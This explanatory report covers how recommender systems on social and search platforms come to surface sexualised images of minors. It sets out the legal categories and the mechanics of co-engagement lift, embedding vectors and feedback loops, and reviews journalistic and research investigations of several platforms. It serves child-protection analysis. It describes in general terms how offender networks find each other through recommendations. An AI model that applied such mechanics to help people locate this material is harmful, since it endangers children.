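# Why feeds and search results surface sexualised images of minors, how platforms respond, and why complaints are slow

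## What counts as a sexualised image of a minor, and how are feeds and search results made?

Recommender systems choose and rank the posts, videos and accounts that people see on social networks, video sites and search pages, usually by predicting what each person will engage with. On several large platforms, these systems have placed sexualised images of minors among ordinary results, suggested accounts that trade in such images, and connected adults who look for them. Some of these images are criminal almost everywhere, others only in some countries, and some began as family photographs. A minor is anyone under 18, whatever the local age of consent.

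### Four kinds of image

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. Most statutes still use the older name, "child pornography", which child-protection bodies have dropped because it hints at consent. ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025), a common glossary for the field, sets out the treaty definitions side by side. Their core is nearly the same. The Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention of 2007 covers visual material of a child in real or simulated sexual conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, from December 2024, also covers material that shows a child present at someone else's sexual activity, and it lets states add text and sound.

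This is the only kind that comes close to being illegal everywhere. *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of 196 countries by the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), found that ten had no law specifically on the subject and another 28 had some law but did not punish simple possession. To work around these differences, police forces and hotlines use Baseline, INTERPOL's list of digital signatures for material that any country should treat as illegal. Baseline covers only images of real, prepubescent children that show sexual activity or have a clear sexual focus. An abuse image of a fifteen-year-old can therefore fall outside Baseline and still be a serious crime in almost every country.

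The law on the other kinds of material is much patchier across countries. Kuo and Raidma (2024) compared the law in 61 countries in *Global CSAM Legislative Overview*, written for INHOPE, the network of national hotlines that take public reports of such images. They relied mostly on information from the hotlines, and the American entries date from 2020.

| Type of material | Illegal | Depends on context | Not illegal | No information |
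|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct | 55 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Digitally generated CSAM | 40 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Apparently self-generated sexual material | 51 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sexualised modelling or posing | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Sexualised images of children | 40 | 5 | 12 | 4 |

(Albania is missing from the self-generated row.) Many countries in the "illegal" column ban the material only under certain conditions. This applies to 17 of the 51 for self-generated material and 11 of the 40 for sexualised images.

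Images that minors made of themselves can also be CSAM; the term "self-generated" only describes who made them. It covers both two sixteen-year-olds in a relationship and a young child acting on a stranger's instructions, so ECPAT advises using the term with care and presuming coercion whenever the child is very young. National laws differ mainly over whether the child has committed an offence. In Hungary a minor may make such an image but not share it. Slovenia does not punish the child even for distributing it. Denmark does not punish the child either, but anyone else who obtains or shares the image is dealing in CSAM. In Britain, *Report Remove*, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline, lets a young person report a sexual image of themselves and have it taken down if it is illegal. This excludes a fair number of images that a teenager might badly want removed.

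In many places, the legality of an AI-generated image depends on how realistic it is. Finland appears in the table's first row as a country where realistic images are illegal and in the second as one where digitally generated images are not. Both entries are correct because Finnish law tolerates only distinctly artificial images, a category that shrinks as image generators improve. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court in 2002 struck down a ban on images that were neither obscene nor made by exploiting real children. The European Union is tightening its rules through an updated directive, which its negotiators agreed on in June 2026. The directive criminalises new technological offences, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), and Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) lists AI that produces abuse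 material among the targets.

AI-generated images are still a small share of all child sexual abuse material, but their number is rising. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, and the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) places them on mainstream commercial platforms as well as the dark web. An image that looks artificial may still involve harm to a real child. Some generated images use a real child's likeness, and if investigators mistake a real image for a synthetic one, nobody may look for the victim.

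A borderline image may be lawful in itself but sexualised by its framing, its comments or the collection around it. ECPAT calls these "sexualised images of children" and observes that none of the main treaties counts them as child pornography unless they also meet the explicit definition. Its glossary gives the example of a family picture that ends up on a forum for people with a sexual interest in children. The picture is unchanged, but the child may now be a victim of exploitation. Legality then depends on the intent of the person who shared it, and countries handle that very differently. The British entries in Kuo and Raidma's survey class sexualised posing as illegal and other sexualised images as lawful. Estonia prohibits sexualised images if the child is under 14. In Germany, sexual comments under a lawful picture can themselves be illegal, so the comments have to be removed even if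 the picture can stay.

This kind causes most of the disputes over removal because whoever complains has usually seen the collection, the comments or the string of similar accounts, while a reviewer who opens one item from a queue sees only a child at the beach. The uploader may be the child, or a parent who has done nothing wrong. Outside bodies also have less basis for requesting removal. A hotline that asks a company to take something down normally relies on the image being illegal, and in 22 of the 49 hotline countries that Kuo and Raidma studied, the hotline does not send removal notices at all. The decision therefore depends on the platform's own rules, which can be stricter than the law but still require someone to judge context.

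### One post, from upload to screen

Suppose a parent posts a video of a school sports day from a public account. Before or shortly after it appears, software compares it with digital fingerprints of images already confirmed as illegal (hash matching), and models called classifiers estimate how likely it is to break a rule. The video correctly passes both checks. The platform also generates and stores a description of the video, including details such as its topic, format and language.

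When somebody opens the app, the system first picks out some hundreds or thousands of posts that might suit them, because no platform can score every post it holds for every visitor. Engineers call this stage candidate generation. Some candidates come from accounts the viewer follows. Others come from strangers, often through co-engagement, where the system treats two posts as related because the same people engage with both. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, notes that social feeds now carry more recommended material and less from friends and followed accounts than they did in 2022.

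Ranking comes next. The system scores each candidate for this viewer, using signals such as past clicks, likes and shares, how long the viewer lingered on similar posts, profile details like age and location, any settings the viewer has changed, and sometimes browsing on other sites. From these it predicts what the viewer will do with the post, and it weights the predictions. A toy version might read:

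score = 2 × (chance of watching to the end) + 5 × (chance of commenting)

If an ordinary viewer has a 50% chance of finishing the sports-day video and a 10% chance of commenting, it scores 1.5. Real systems use neural networks with far more inputs, and platforms choose the goal, which may be time spent, satisfaction in surveys, variety, or a mix of these. Social platforms mostly choose engagement, and according to the eSafety Commissioner, such systems rarely distinguish pleased viewers from appalled ones.

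Some platforms also lower the scores of content that comes close to breaking a rule without breaking it. Such content can still rank highly for the viewers most drawn to it. In the toy formula, the predicted chances for a viewer with a strong taste for borderline posts might be 90% and 40%, which gives a score of 3.8. If the platform halves that to 1.9, the post still ranks above an ordinary one that scores 1.5. The penalty has the most effect on what less interested viewers see.

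An eligibility filter is a rule or model that decides whether an item or account may be recommended at all. An item that fails is removed, however high its score. Platforms may run the filter before ranking, to save computing, after ranking, or at both points. The platform then shows the remaining items in ranked order, with some shuffling to avoid repetition, and uses what the viewer does as a signal when choosing what to show next.

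### Staying up and being recommended

The filter exists because platforms decide separately whether a post may stay up and whether to recommend it to people who never asked for it. The first decision depends on the law and the platform's published rules. Removing a post affects everyone who might want to see it, and a mistaken removal takes away someone's speech or family album. Wrongly withholding a recommendation only reduces the uploader's reach, so the company can act on much weaker suspicion. The sports-day video can stay visible to the grandparents who follow the account without ever being recommended to strangers. This is often the most sensible option for borderline images, since nobody has to prove what a stranger meant by collecting them.

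A filter strict enough to make a difference to feeds and search results will also catch young athletes, children's charities and teenage musicians. They may not know why their audience has vanished, because a loss of reach is much harder to notice than a deletion. When a platform answers a complaint by stating that a post does not break its rules, it has addressed only whether the post can stay up. The complainant may have been asking whether the platform should show it in feeds and search results.

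### Search, suggestions, accounts and autoplay

Other parts of a platform that show ranked results use much the same steps as the feed, but with different inputs and sometimes different kinds of items.

In search, candidate generation depends mostly on the viewer's words. The system finds posts or pages that match the words or their apparent meaning, then ranks them by relevance and usually by something personal, such as location. Search suggestions, the phrases that appear as a person types or beneath the results, rank queries instead of posts. They come largely from what other people have searched for, so they can show someone a query they would not have thought of. Blocking the results for one phrase achieves little if the search box then suggests a similar one.

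"Accounts to follow" ranks people, typically using shared followers, phone contacts and similar behaviour. These recommendations can have a longer effect than a single post in a feed, because following an account brings in everything it later publishes. Autoplay selects the next video based on the one on screen and plays its top result without the viewer choosing it.

These surfaces often have separate code, and in big companies separate teams, so an eligibility rule on one does not automatically apply to the others. An account excluded from feed recommendations may still appear in search results or in the list of people to follow.

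### Who sees the result

The same fault has different effects depending on who sees the images. One case is an adult who seeks sexualised images of minors. This person could find some without help, but the recommender speeds up the search by learning the interest, supplying more images, and suggesting accounts and people that share it. This harms the children in the images and those put at risk by a growing market. Detecting this failure requires checking what the system offers an account that has already shown the interest, because a test with a new account will usually find nothing.

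The system can also fail by showing the material to an ordinary user who has shown no interest in it, perhaps after an innocent search or a run of autoplayed videos. The eSafety Commissioner makes the same distinction for violent and extreme content, which determined people find anyway but which recommenders also show to people who were not searching for it. This failure is the one most likely to produce a complaint, because the person who sees the material has every reason to object. Complaints are a poor guide to the first failure because its audience does not want to report the material.

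Platforms can also recommend a child's account to strangers, even when no illegal image is involved. For example, a thirteen-year-old posts dance videos, the system detects that certain adults linger on them, and it recommends the account to similar adults or lists those adults among the people the child may know. The eSafety Commissioner includes follower suggestions that press children into contact with potentially dangerous adults among the risks of recommender design. The child sees no offending content, only new followers and perhaps new messages, and may be pleased. Removing images from search results, however thoroughly, does not fix this problem. The remedy is to change which accounts the system recommends, and to whom.

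## How does a ranking system come to surface these images?

A recommender can assemble lawful videos of children into a sexualised collection using only a record of who watched what, even if nothing in its code represents children, sex or abuse. One long-established method suggests videos that share viewers with the current one. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, which describes a Google demonstration of an alternative, explains that this method ignores what the videos contain and relies on how many people watched one video right after the other.

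### Two videos with the same viewers

Raw counts of shared viewers can mislead, because two hugely popular videos will share many viewers by accident. Engineers therefore often divide the overlap they observe by the overlap they would expect by chance, and call the result lift:

lift = people who watched both ÷ people expected to watch both by chance

Favier, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?*, write lift as p_ij ÷ (p_i × p_j), where p_i and p_j are the shares of users who watched each item and p_ij is the share who watched both. A lift of 1 means the audiences overlap as much as they would by chance.

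Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users, and two families each upload a lawful home video of their children. Each video gets 1,000 viewers. One user in a thousand has watched the second video, so we would expect one of the first video's 1,000 viewers to have watched it too by chance. If 60 accounts have watched both, the overlap is 60 times what chance would produce, a ratio called lift. The system therefore offers the second video to the other 940 viewers of the first.

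Those 940 may be mostly friends, relatives and people who came across a home video by chance. The 60 may be adults with a sexual interest in children or grandparents of children who swim for the same club, and the calculation would be the same either way.

Two items can have a lift above 1 even when the people who view them share no interest. Favier and colleagues imagine a service with 100 equally popular films, where half the users watch any given film with probability 0.01 and the other half with probability 0.20. Everyone chooses at random, yet any two films share 1.82 times as many viewers as chance predicts, because someone who has seen one film is probably a heavy viewer and so is more likely to have seen another. The effect is larger in MovieLens-1M, a public set of real film ratings, where a typical pair of films has a lift of about 3 and differences in how much people watch account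 for nearly all of it.

For rarely watched items, this effect alone gives a lift of 1 + (s ÷ m)², where m is the average level of activity and s is its standard deviation. To reach 60 this way, s would have to be nearly eight times m. So the 60 accounts very probably have something in common, and the system has measured that correctly, but it has no information about what the common interest is.

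### Why a small group can dominate

The 60 accounts are only 6% of each video's audience. They matter so much because chance predicts almost no overlap between small audiences. The same platform would produce these figures for pairs of videos with different numbers of viewers:

| Viewers of each video | Shared viewers expected by chance | Shared viewers observed | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
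| 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,060 | 1.006 |

Two people are enough to create a strong link between two videos with 100 viewers each, while 60 determined viewers make no visible difference to the link between two very popular videos. Most family videos have tiny audiences, so their connections to other videos can depend on whoever takes an unusual interest in them.

Lift favours rare items, and engineers have several ways to correct for this. One is cosine similarity, which divides the number of shared viewers by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. The two home videos then score 60 ÷ 1,000, or 0.06. Popular videos can score much higher with each other, but those scores have little effect here because the system is choosing what to offer people who watched the first home video. Even a video that all 1,000,000 users had watched would score only about 0.03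 with it, so the second home video still ranks above anything linked to the first only by chance.

Another correction, smoothing, adds imaginary observations to the real ones. *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (Daniëls, De Pauw and Goethals, 2026) recommends a version that starts by assuming two items are unrelated, so that items with little data have little effect. If engineers add 1,000 imaginary viewers who behave as chance predicts to the first video's audience in each pair, the lift of 200 in the table falls to about 19, while the lift of 60 falls only to about 30. Smoothing works well against coincidences, but it does not remove a real pattern, such as 60 people doing the same thing.

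Engineers can also ignore every pair of items with fewer shared users than a set minimum, but this makes recommendations worse for everyone with an unusual interest. *Support Thresholds, Not Algorithms, Limit Rare-Association Recovery in Co-Purchase Networks* (2026) tested the idea on shopping baskets. A standard method with such a minimum recovered 22–28% of the rare, strong associations, while a method that tested each link statistically recovered 80–100%. On a video platform, the lost links would include those between beekeepers' videos or between songs in a minority language. Helping people find such things is a large part of a recommender's purpose, so a platform has good reason to keep the minimum low.

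### Vectors: retrieval by closeness

A platform with billions of posts needs something more compact than a table of every user paired with every post, so many platforms give each user and each post a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. In a common design, described in X's documentation for its For You feed (X, 2026), one neural network turns a user's past activity into a vector, and a second network does the same for each post. The system scores how well a user and a post match by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their vectors and adding up the results. With only two numbers per vector, a user at (2, 1) scores 6 with a post at (3, 0) and 3 with a post at (0, 3), so the system retrieves the first post ahead of the second. The small model that X released publicly uses 256 numbers per vector.

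Nobody decides what each number in these vectors stands for. *SocRipple* (2025), by Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, three engineers at Meta, describes training such vectors on records of what people liked or otherwise engaged with. For each video a user engaged with, training raises that video's score for the user relative to the other videos in the same batch. If the same people engage with two videos, both videos' vectors have to match those users' vectors, so they tend to end up close together. *CAMIE* (2026), which covers product advertisements on Snapchat, describes training directly on pairs of items that the same person engaged with.

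In the example, training would pull the two home videos towards each other and towards the 60 accounts. If those accounts watch many such videos, the videos can end up grouped in one region of the map. The system can then show the whole group to anyone whose vector moves close to that region. Lift links only videos that already share viewers, whereas vectors can link two videos through a chain of similar viewers even if nobody has watched both.

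Newer systems also use what a video looks like. *VCG* (2026), about the video feed of the fashion retailer Zalando, contrasts recommending a video based on who else watched it with recommending it because its look matches the user's visual style. The second method can be used for a video that nobody has watched. Several large platforms now build it in through semantic IDs, short codes that similar items partly share. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta, and *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes their use at YouTube for both selecting candidate videos and ranking them, with each viewer's watch history among the inputs.

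These codes can place a new home video near older ones that it resembles, so it may be recommended to their audience before anyone has watched it. Better recognition of content does not prevent the problem by itself. Depending on how engineers use it, a model that reliably tells children's gymnastics from cooking can help a platform restrict the gymnastics videos or help a recommender supply them to an adult who watches nothing else.

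### The feedback loop

Each recommendation produces new data. Suppose 47 of the 940 people offered the second home video, or 5%, click on it. Now 107 people have watched both videos. The second video has 1,047 viewers, the overlap expected by chance is 1.047, and the lift has risen from 60 to about 102. None of the 47 needs to have a sexual interest in children. They clicked because the platform showed them the video, and the next calculation counts their clicks as further evidence that the videos belong together.

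*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how early biases accumulate in recommender systems. What a system shows affects what people do, and their behaviour becomes training data that affects what the system shows next. Platforms can weaken this feedback loop by accounting for which videos they offered as well as which ones people chose, or by deliberately showing a wider mix when they are unsure what someone likes.

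The first viewers of a new video especially affect who sees it next. In the *SocRipple* design, the system first promotes a new video to the uploader's followers. Later, when someone else opens their feed, the system finds the users whose vectors are closest to that person's and collects the new videos those users engaged with in the previous 24 hours. It ranks these videos by how many of the similar users engaged with them, how similar those users are, and how recent each video is.

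Jaspal and colleagues measured what share of the new videos people engaged with were among the 200 the system had retrieved for them. The share was 4.8% when the system used followers alone, 6.7% when it also used the viewer's social connections, and 13.2% when it added similar users instead. In a two-week live trial on a large video platform, the share of distribution going to videos less than a day old rose by 36%, and people engaged with them at about the same rate as before. This is an improvement for most uploaders. But if several of the first people to engage with a family's video are adults with a sexual interest in children, the system is designed to show it to more people like them.

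A loop also develops within each person's feed. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which following an account had the strongest effect on TikTok's recommendations, ahead of likes and watch time. Watch time may still contribute a great deal, because every video produces some without the viewer pressing anything. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research showing that the feed often amplifies content matching a person's interests within 200 recommendations. It also gives a median of about 90 videos watched per day, so a typical user would reach 200 in just over two days.

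### Search suggestions and suggested accounts

Search suggestions can develop from past queries in a similar way. A typical system counts how people complete a phrase and what they search for next. Suppose 200 people search for an innocent but unusual phrase, and 30 of them follow it with the same second phrase, which leads to sexualised images of minors. The system may then suggest the second phrase to the other 170. Some of them will click it out of curiosity or by mistake, which raises the count. If the first phrase were common, those 30 searches would be too small a share of the millions that follow it to have much effect.

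A suggested query can do more harm than a suggested video because people who see it can reuse the phrase on another service. Platforms can block specific suggestions or require a minimum number of searches before a phrase appears, but this again makes suggestions less useful to people with rare but legitimate interests.

To suggest accounts, the system can apply the lift calculation to follows instead of views. If the same 60 people follow two accounts that otherwise have little in common, it suggests the second account to the first one's other followers. The two accounts may belong to families or to people who trade abuse images. In the second case, a person who finds one such account can be shown others, along with the accounts of their followers. Without the recommender, making those contacts would usually take time and some trust between strangers.

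Similar viewing histories can also lead a platform to introduce a child to an adult stranger. A thirteen-year-old who posts dance videos probably watches a lot of videos by other thirteen-year-olds, and so does an adult with a sexual interest in them, so their vectors are close together. Shared taste is a reasonable basis for recommending videos in general, but a terrible one for suggesting that a child and an adult stranger talk. To avoid such introductions, a platform has to use age or other information about the relationship, because viewing data alone do not contain it.

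### Why the eligibility filter may not stop this

Both home videos correctly pass the eligibility filter. Their content is the same whether a grandparent sees one of them or a stranger sees fifty similar videos in a row.

The problem therefore lies partly in the sequence of posts a feed shows. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that when feeds show people a narrow range of views, every post may be acceptable while the pattern of exposure is a concern, and that finding this pattern requires looking at repeated exposure and the network behind it. With sexualised images of minors, the pattern also harms the children in the videos, who can become objects of sexual attention for thousands of strangers, whatever effect the feed has on viewers.

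In a comparable case, the eSafety Commissioner says some platforms recommend videos about eating disorder relapse to people who watch videos about recovery. Such a video may help one person and hurt another, so no single label can be right for both. A home video of a child likewise needs different treatment for different viewers.

X's documentation shows how a platform can use a person's sequence of past activity to rank posts without applying its rules to that sequence. The ranking model uses this history to predict 15 kinds of response, including likes, replies and reports. It scores each post independently of the others in the batch. After the system selects the highest-scoring posts, a visibility filter checks them individually and removes those that are deleted, spam, violent or otherwise barred. The same release also includes tools for classifying posts and enforcing X's policies, and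 X may run other checks that the documentation does not describe.

The formula also subtracts points based on the predicted chance that a viewer will block, mute or report, which protects people who would object. Suppose a platform subtracts 20 times the predicted chance of a report. A borderline post loses 1 point for a viewer with a 5% chance of reporting it, but only 0.02 points for a viewer with a 0.1% chance. An adult who seeks sexualised images of minors is very unlikely to report them, so the penalty is smallest in the feeds where it is most needed.

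Timing also makes these videos harder to filter. Signs that strangers have sexualised a home video, such as their comments and the other videos they watch, appear only after they have found it. User reports and human review take longer. A system like *SocRipple* can start promoting the video soon after upload and use the first reactions as they arrive. By the time a reviewer sees the sexual comments, the recommender may already have brought the people who wrote them to the video.

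Removing the video at that point does not necessarily remove its effect on later recommendations. Jaspal and colleagues recompute each user's vector daily from past engagement. Unless engineers also delete the interactions with the video, those interactions can keep the same viewers' vectors close together and help send the next family's video to them.

A check on the sequence would have to assess the viewer, or a group of viewers, as well as the post. It might look for adult accounts whose recommendations have filled up with children they have no connection to. Some swimming coaches, children's clothes designers and parents planning a party would fit that description for good reasons. The platform could stop recommending strangers' children to these accounts and leave their searches and followed accounts alone. A mistake would then be much less serious than a false accusation or a ban.

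### Misuse or the wrong objective?

The 60 accounts did not have to trick the system to create the link. They watched two public videos, and the system did what its engineers built it to do with any strong overlap. The example gives some support to the common explanation that the recommender is a neutral tool that bad actors misuse. Without those accounts the link would not exist, and if the platform identified them early and discarded their activity, the lift would fall to around the level of chance. But that explanation also leaves out the other 940 people, who received a recommendation based on an interest they may not share.

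The other explanation is that the ranking system has the wrong objective. A platform that rewards engagement will promote whatever holds attention, including material that people watch in disbelief. This explains well what happens to ordinary users. If the platform instead asked viewers whether they wanted more of the same, most would say no and the system could stop promoting it to them. But adults who seek the images would say yes, so a recommender that optimises satisfaction could be even more effective at finding the images for them than one that optimises clicks. The objective also has little to do with the first step in the example, since lift measures shared audiences however the platform later uses that measurement.

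The two explanations do predict different results in some tests:

| Test | If misuse is the main cause | If the objective is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the small group's activity and retrain | The images largely disappear from recommendations | Many still appear |
| Keep all the data but rank by satisfaction instead of engagement | Little changes | Exposure falls sharply |
| Use a test account that shows no interest in children | It rarely meets the images | It meets them through ordinary browsing |

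Changing what the ranking system optimises for might protect most viewers but do nothing about accounts that already show an interest in sexualised images of minors. Each test therefore needs separate results for the two groups, because an average over all users would almost completely hide the second group.

Only a platform can run the first two tests on its live system. X has published code, but PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted that the January release omitted the trained model and the weights for each type of engagement. The May release added a small trained model, so outsiders can now run retrieval and ranking together, but they still cannot replay what happened to real users.

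Outsiders can run the third test and improve it by copying accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to duplicate TikTok test accounts from the same initial run, so that researchers can give each copy a different feed control and compare the results. The same approach could compare a personalised feed with a chronological one. If sexualised images of minors appeared equally often in both, personalisation would be an unlikely cause. Researchers would need many copies, since two identical accounts can receive different posts by chance.

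Studies of other kinds of content give mixed evidence on whether recommenders are neutral tools. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises two experiments with test accounts on Twitter. In one, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) imitated users from different communities and found that the algorithmic feed showed them more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources. The platform's design seems to have changed the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality. The other experiment, on the "Who to Follow" feature, gives more support to the neutral-tool view. Test accounts that accepted the suggestions ended up in less homogeneous networks than those that ignored them and expanded their networks on their own.

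Neither result applies directly to sexualised images of minors. People with similar politics can find each other openly on Twitter, so they may need little help from a recommender. Adults looking for these images have strong reasons to hide their interest, so a recommender that connects them through what they watch could make a much larger difference.

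## What have outside investigations found, and how far can they be trusted?

Since 2019, journalists and researchers have documented recommenders making connections of this kind on YouTube, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok, and related failures in Bing's search suggestions and Meta's advertising. The companies have seldom denied that the material was there, but they usually dispute how many people would come across it. Most of the investigations provide little evidence on that question.

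### YouTube and Bing, 2019

In February 2019 Matt Watson, a YouTube creator, posted a 20-minute video in which he opened a new account and, within a few clicks, was recommended almost entirely videos of young girls. Most of the videos were innocent, but many of the comments under them were sexual. Disney, Nestlé, Epic Games and other companies suspended their YouTube advertising within days. YouTube deleted hundreds of channels and turned off comments on tens of millions of videos. Watson's test was crude, since he chose the clicks himself and had nothing to compare the result with, but it showed that someone with a new account could reach these videos within minutes.

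More systematic evidence came in June, when Max Fisher and Amanda Taub of The New York Times reported on work by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who had been studying YouTube in Brazil. The researchers' program opened a video, followed the top recommendations and repeated this thousands of times to map where YouTube tended to send people. The recommendations led from sexual videos of adults to videos of younger and younger people, and eventually to families' home videos of children. One Brazilian mother found that a video her ten-year-old had posted of an afternoon with a friend had around 400,000 views.

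A program made the clicks, so one person's tastes cannot explain the drift. But the program started from sexual videos and always followed the recommendations, which real viewers often ignore, so the map shows which routes existed but not how many people took them. YouTube replied that it was not clear its recommendations pulled viewers in any one direction. It also declined to stop recommending children's videos altogether, because creators depend on that traffic. Soon after the reporters contacted the company, some of the links between the videos disappeared. YouTube attributed this to routine adjustments, but the change meant that nobody could rerun the test under the same conditions.

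Search engines had a similar problem. In January 2019, TechCrunch published the results of a test it had commissioned from AntiToxin, an Israeli online-safety company. With Bing's adult-content filter switched off, some searches returned CSAM, and Bing then suggested further searches that led to more. A person with no interest in such images might have typed at least one of the starting queries. Microsoft conceded that the results were unacceptable and removed them. That November, The New York Times reported that its own automated check of Bing and other search engines had found dozens of results that matched known CSAM.

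### Instagram and Twitter, 2023

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the abuse of online platforms, carried out the most detailed of the older investigations after a tip from The Wall Street Journal. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, DiResta and Stamos, 2023) mapped networks of accounts whose owners presented themselves as minors and advertised sexual images for sale. The Journal reported 405 seller accounts on Instagram and 128 on Twitter.

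In Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, a podcast episode with all three authors, Thiel describes what Instagram recommended to someone who followed a handful of these accounts. Almost all the suggestions were for other accounts in the same network, sometimes 40 or 50 sellers on one page, with some buyers among them. Twitter suggested a few related accounts and then moved on to famous ones, such as a basketball league. This rough comparison suggests that mixing in unrelated accounts reduces how much of the network a recommender shows people, but it can't settle the matter because the two services also differed in size, rules and audience.

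The totals are best read as minimums, since the team traced only what was publicly visible. But Thiel allows that impersonators or scammers may have run some of the accounts, which could inflate the totals, although most looked to him like children aged 12 to 17. Most of what the sellers showed publicly on Instagram was not itself illegal.

The finding about Twitter's images is firmer because it didn't depend on training an account or judging anyone's intentions. The team ran pictures from Twitter through PhotoDNA, a widely used hash-matching tool, and found matches with known CSAM on public profiles. Twitter should have blocked those images automatically. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* describes the fault as a regression, which Twitter fixed after the researchers reported it.

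Meta set up a task force and told the Journal that users saw child exploitation in fewer than one in 10,000 of the posts they viewed. Stamos, who once ran security at Facebook, thought this was the wrong measure. He argued that the share of views that break a rule is useful for hate speech, where the aim is to protect people who don't want to see it. But buyers and sellers of CSAM want to find each other, so how often a random user comes across them is a poor measure of the harm. He also thought the number was strangely high for a company with three billion users.

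In November 2023 the Journal published a test of Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. Its reporters set up accounts that showed interest only in lawful public accounts of children, such as young athletes. Reels showed them sexualised videos of children and sexual videos of adults, mixed with advertisements for well-known brands. When the reporters made the accounts more like those of the adults who followed these children, the recommendations became more disturbing. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results. Meta objected that the reporters had manufactured an experience that did not represent what billions of people see.

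### TikTok, 2026

Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, ran a longer test on TikTok and published it in November 2026. Maldita.es' *La investigación* (2026) describes how the team spent 35 days using the app as an adult with a sexual interest in children would, deliberately training its algorithm. By the end, according to Maldita.es' *TikTok* (2026), the main feed was full of accounts selling CSAM, and the app was prompting the team to follow them. Several sellers had followed the test account before it contacted them, so TikTok was probably also recommending the account to them. The app also suggested live streams by young girls.

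*La Fiscalia investiga TikTok per l’abús sexual infantil* (2026) reports that the team recorded 1,183 explicit videos from only about 200 profiles, with 48 million views in total. The same person may account for several views, and the total does not separate views that came from recommendations from those that came through search or outside links. Still, an average of about 40,000 views per video is hard to reconcile with a trade that only its members can find.

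Maldita.es' *Lo que TikTok no controla* (2026) counts 26,271 profiles of "potential" offenders, a label the team assigned based on how the accounts behaved. This is not a count of criminals, because some of these people may have committed no offence and one person can run several accounts.

The team also reported 50 of the videos to TikTok as illegal. Maldita.es' *Denunciamos a TikTok vídeos de abuso sexual infantil explícito en su plataforma* (2026) records that TikTok deleted 5, blocked 13 in Spain only, and took no action on the other 32. The 50 videos had 8.8 million views in total, an average of 176,000 each, which is more than four times the average for the whole collection. The result therefore applies best to widely seen videos, which TikTok also had the most opportunity to catch.

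An earlier test, Maldita.es' *TikTok agreed with 99% of our reports of child sexual abuse* (2026), published in May, had a different outcome. TikTok accepted nearly every report but left 70% of the reported accounts online, despite its policy of permanent bans for a first severe violation. After a still earlier Maldita.es investigation, TikTok told Euronews (2025) that it was "fully committed" to preventing CSAM. Público's *La Fiscal de Criminalidad Informática denuncia en el juzgado a TikTok* (2026) reported that Spanish prosecutors had brought the November evidence before a court and asked for the urgent removal of the videos. No court has yet ruled on the accusation.

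The journalist Denkinson came across the same sort of network by accident while looking into a teenage video trend, as she describes in *They trade child sex abuse material. They find each other on TikTok* (Prospect, October 2026). After she had scrolled for three days, the app recommended a clip of a boy and a man playing. The comments under it showed that the account was advertising CSAM for trade. From there she found 176 accounts with more than two million followers in total, though some people followed several of the accounts.

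Denkinson's case is more worrying than the Maldita.es test because she had shown no interest in children, but it is weaker evidence because it is one person's experience and she might have been unlucky. TikTok recommended the first account to her, and she found the rest through her own reporting. The total of 176 therefore measures the size of the network she could trace, and only the first clip is evidence of what TikTok recommends to an ordinary user.

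### Meta's advertising, 2026

Unlike ordinary posts, advertisements come from paying advertisers, and Meta checks them against its rules before they run. A delivery system then picks which users will see them. Because of the prior review, a failure here is harder to excuse as an oversight caused by the volume of uploads.

In early July 2026 the BBC reported that Instagram in India had run paid ads for CSAM that linked to sellers on a messaging app. According to Outlook Business' *From usernames to child sexual abuse ads*, the BBC also found that Instagram had recommended sexually explicit content before showing the ads. Meta replied that it did not "knowingly and deliberately" target such ads and had removed them. MediaPost's *Meta* adds that the BBC found more such ads days later.

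A month later the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that campaigns to hold technology companies accountable, gave the magazine Wired 53 advertisements that contained CSAM. Most showed a photograph of a child that had been altered with AI. By September TTP had found 332 advertisements, according to its report *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The increase partly reflects more searching, so it doesn't show that the number of advertisements rose sixfold.

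This investigation used Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements that have run on its platforms, rather than a test account, so Meta can't object that the researchers trained the system to produce the result. However, the archive has large gaps. It keeps advertisements from the European Union and Britain for a year, but most American ones disappear as soon as they stop running. It also gives the number of people reached only for certain regions.

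Meta gave its fullest reply in AdNews' *Ads for child sexual exploitation reportedly ran across Instagram and Facebook* (2026). It said that most of the first 53 had reached very few people, that its systems had already disabled many, and that many predated a new detection tool. It added that outsiders could see them only because it kept an archive, and that this was "not a systemic failure". Parts of this hold up better than others:

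| Meta's reply in August | What TTP found |
|---|---|
| The advertisements had minimal reach | About 29,000 people in the EU and 6,800 in Britain, or some 108 per advertisement; 262 of the 332 also ran in the United States, where the archive gives no reach |
| Many predated the new detection tool | More ran in mid-August, and dozens more appeared after a clean-up in early September |
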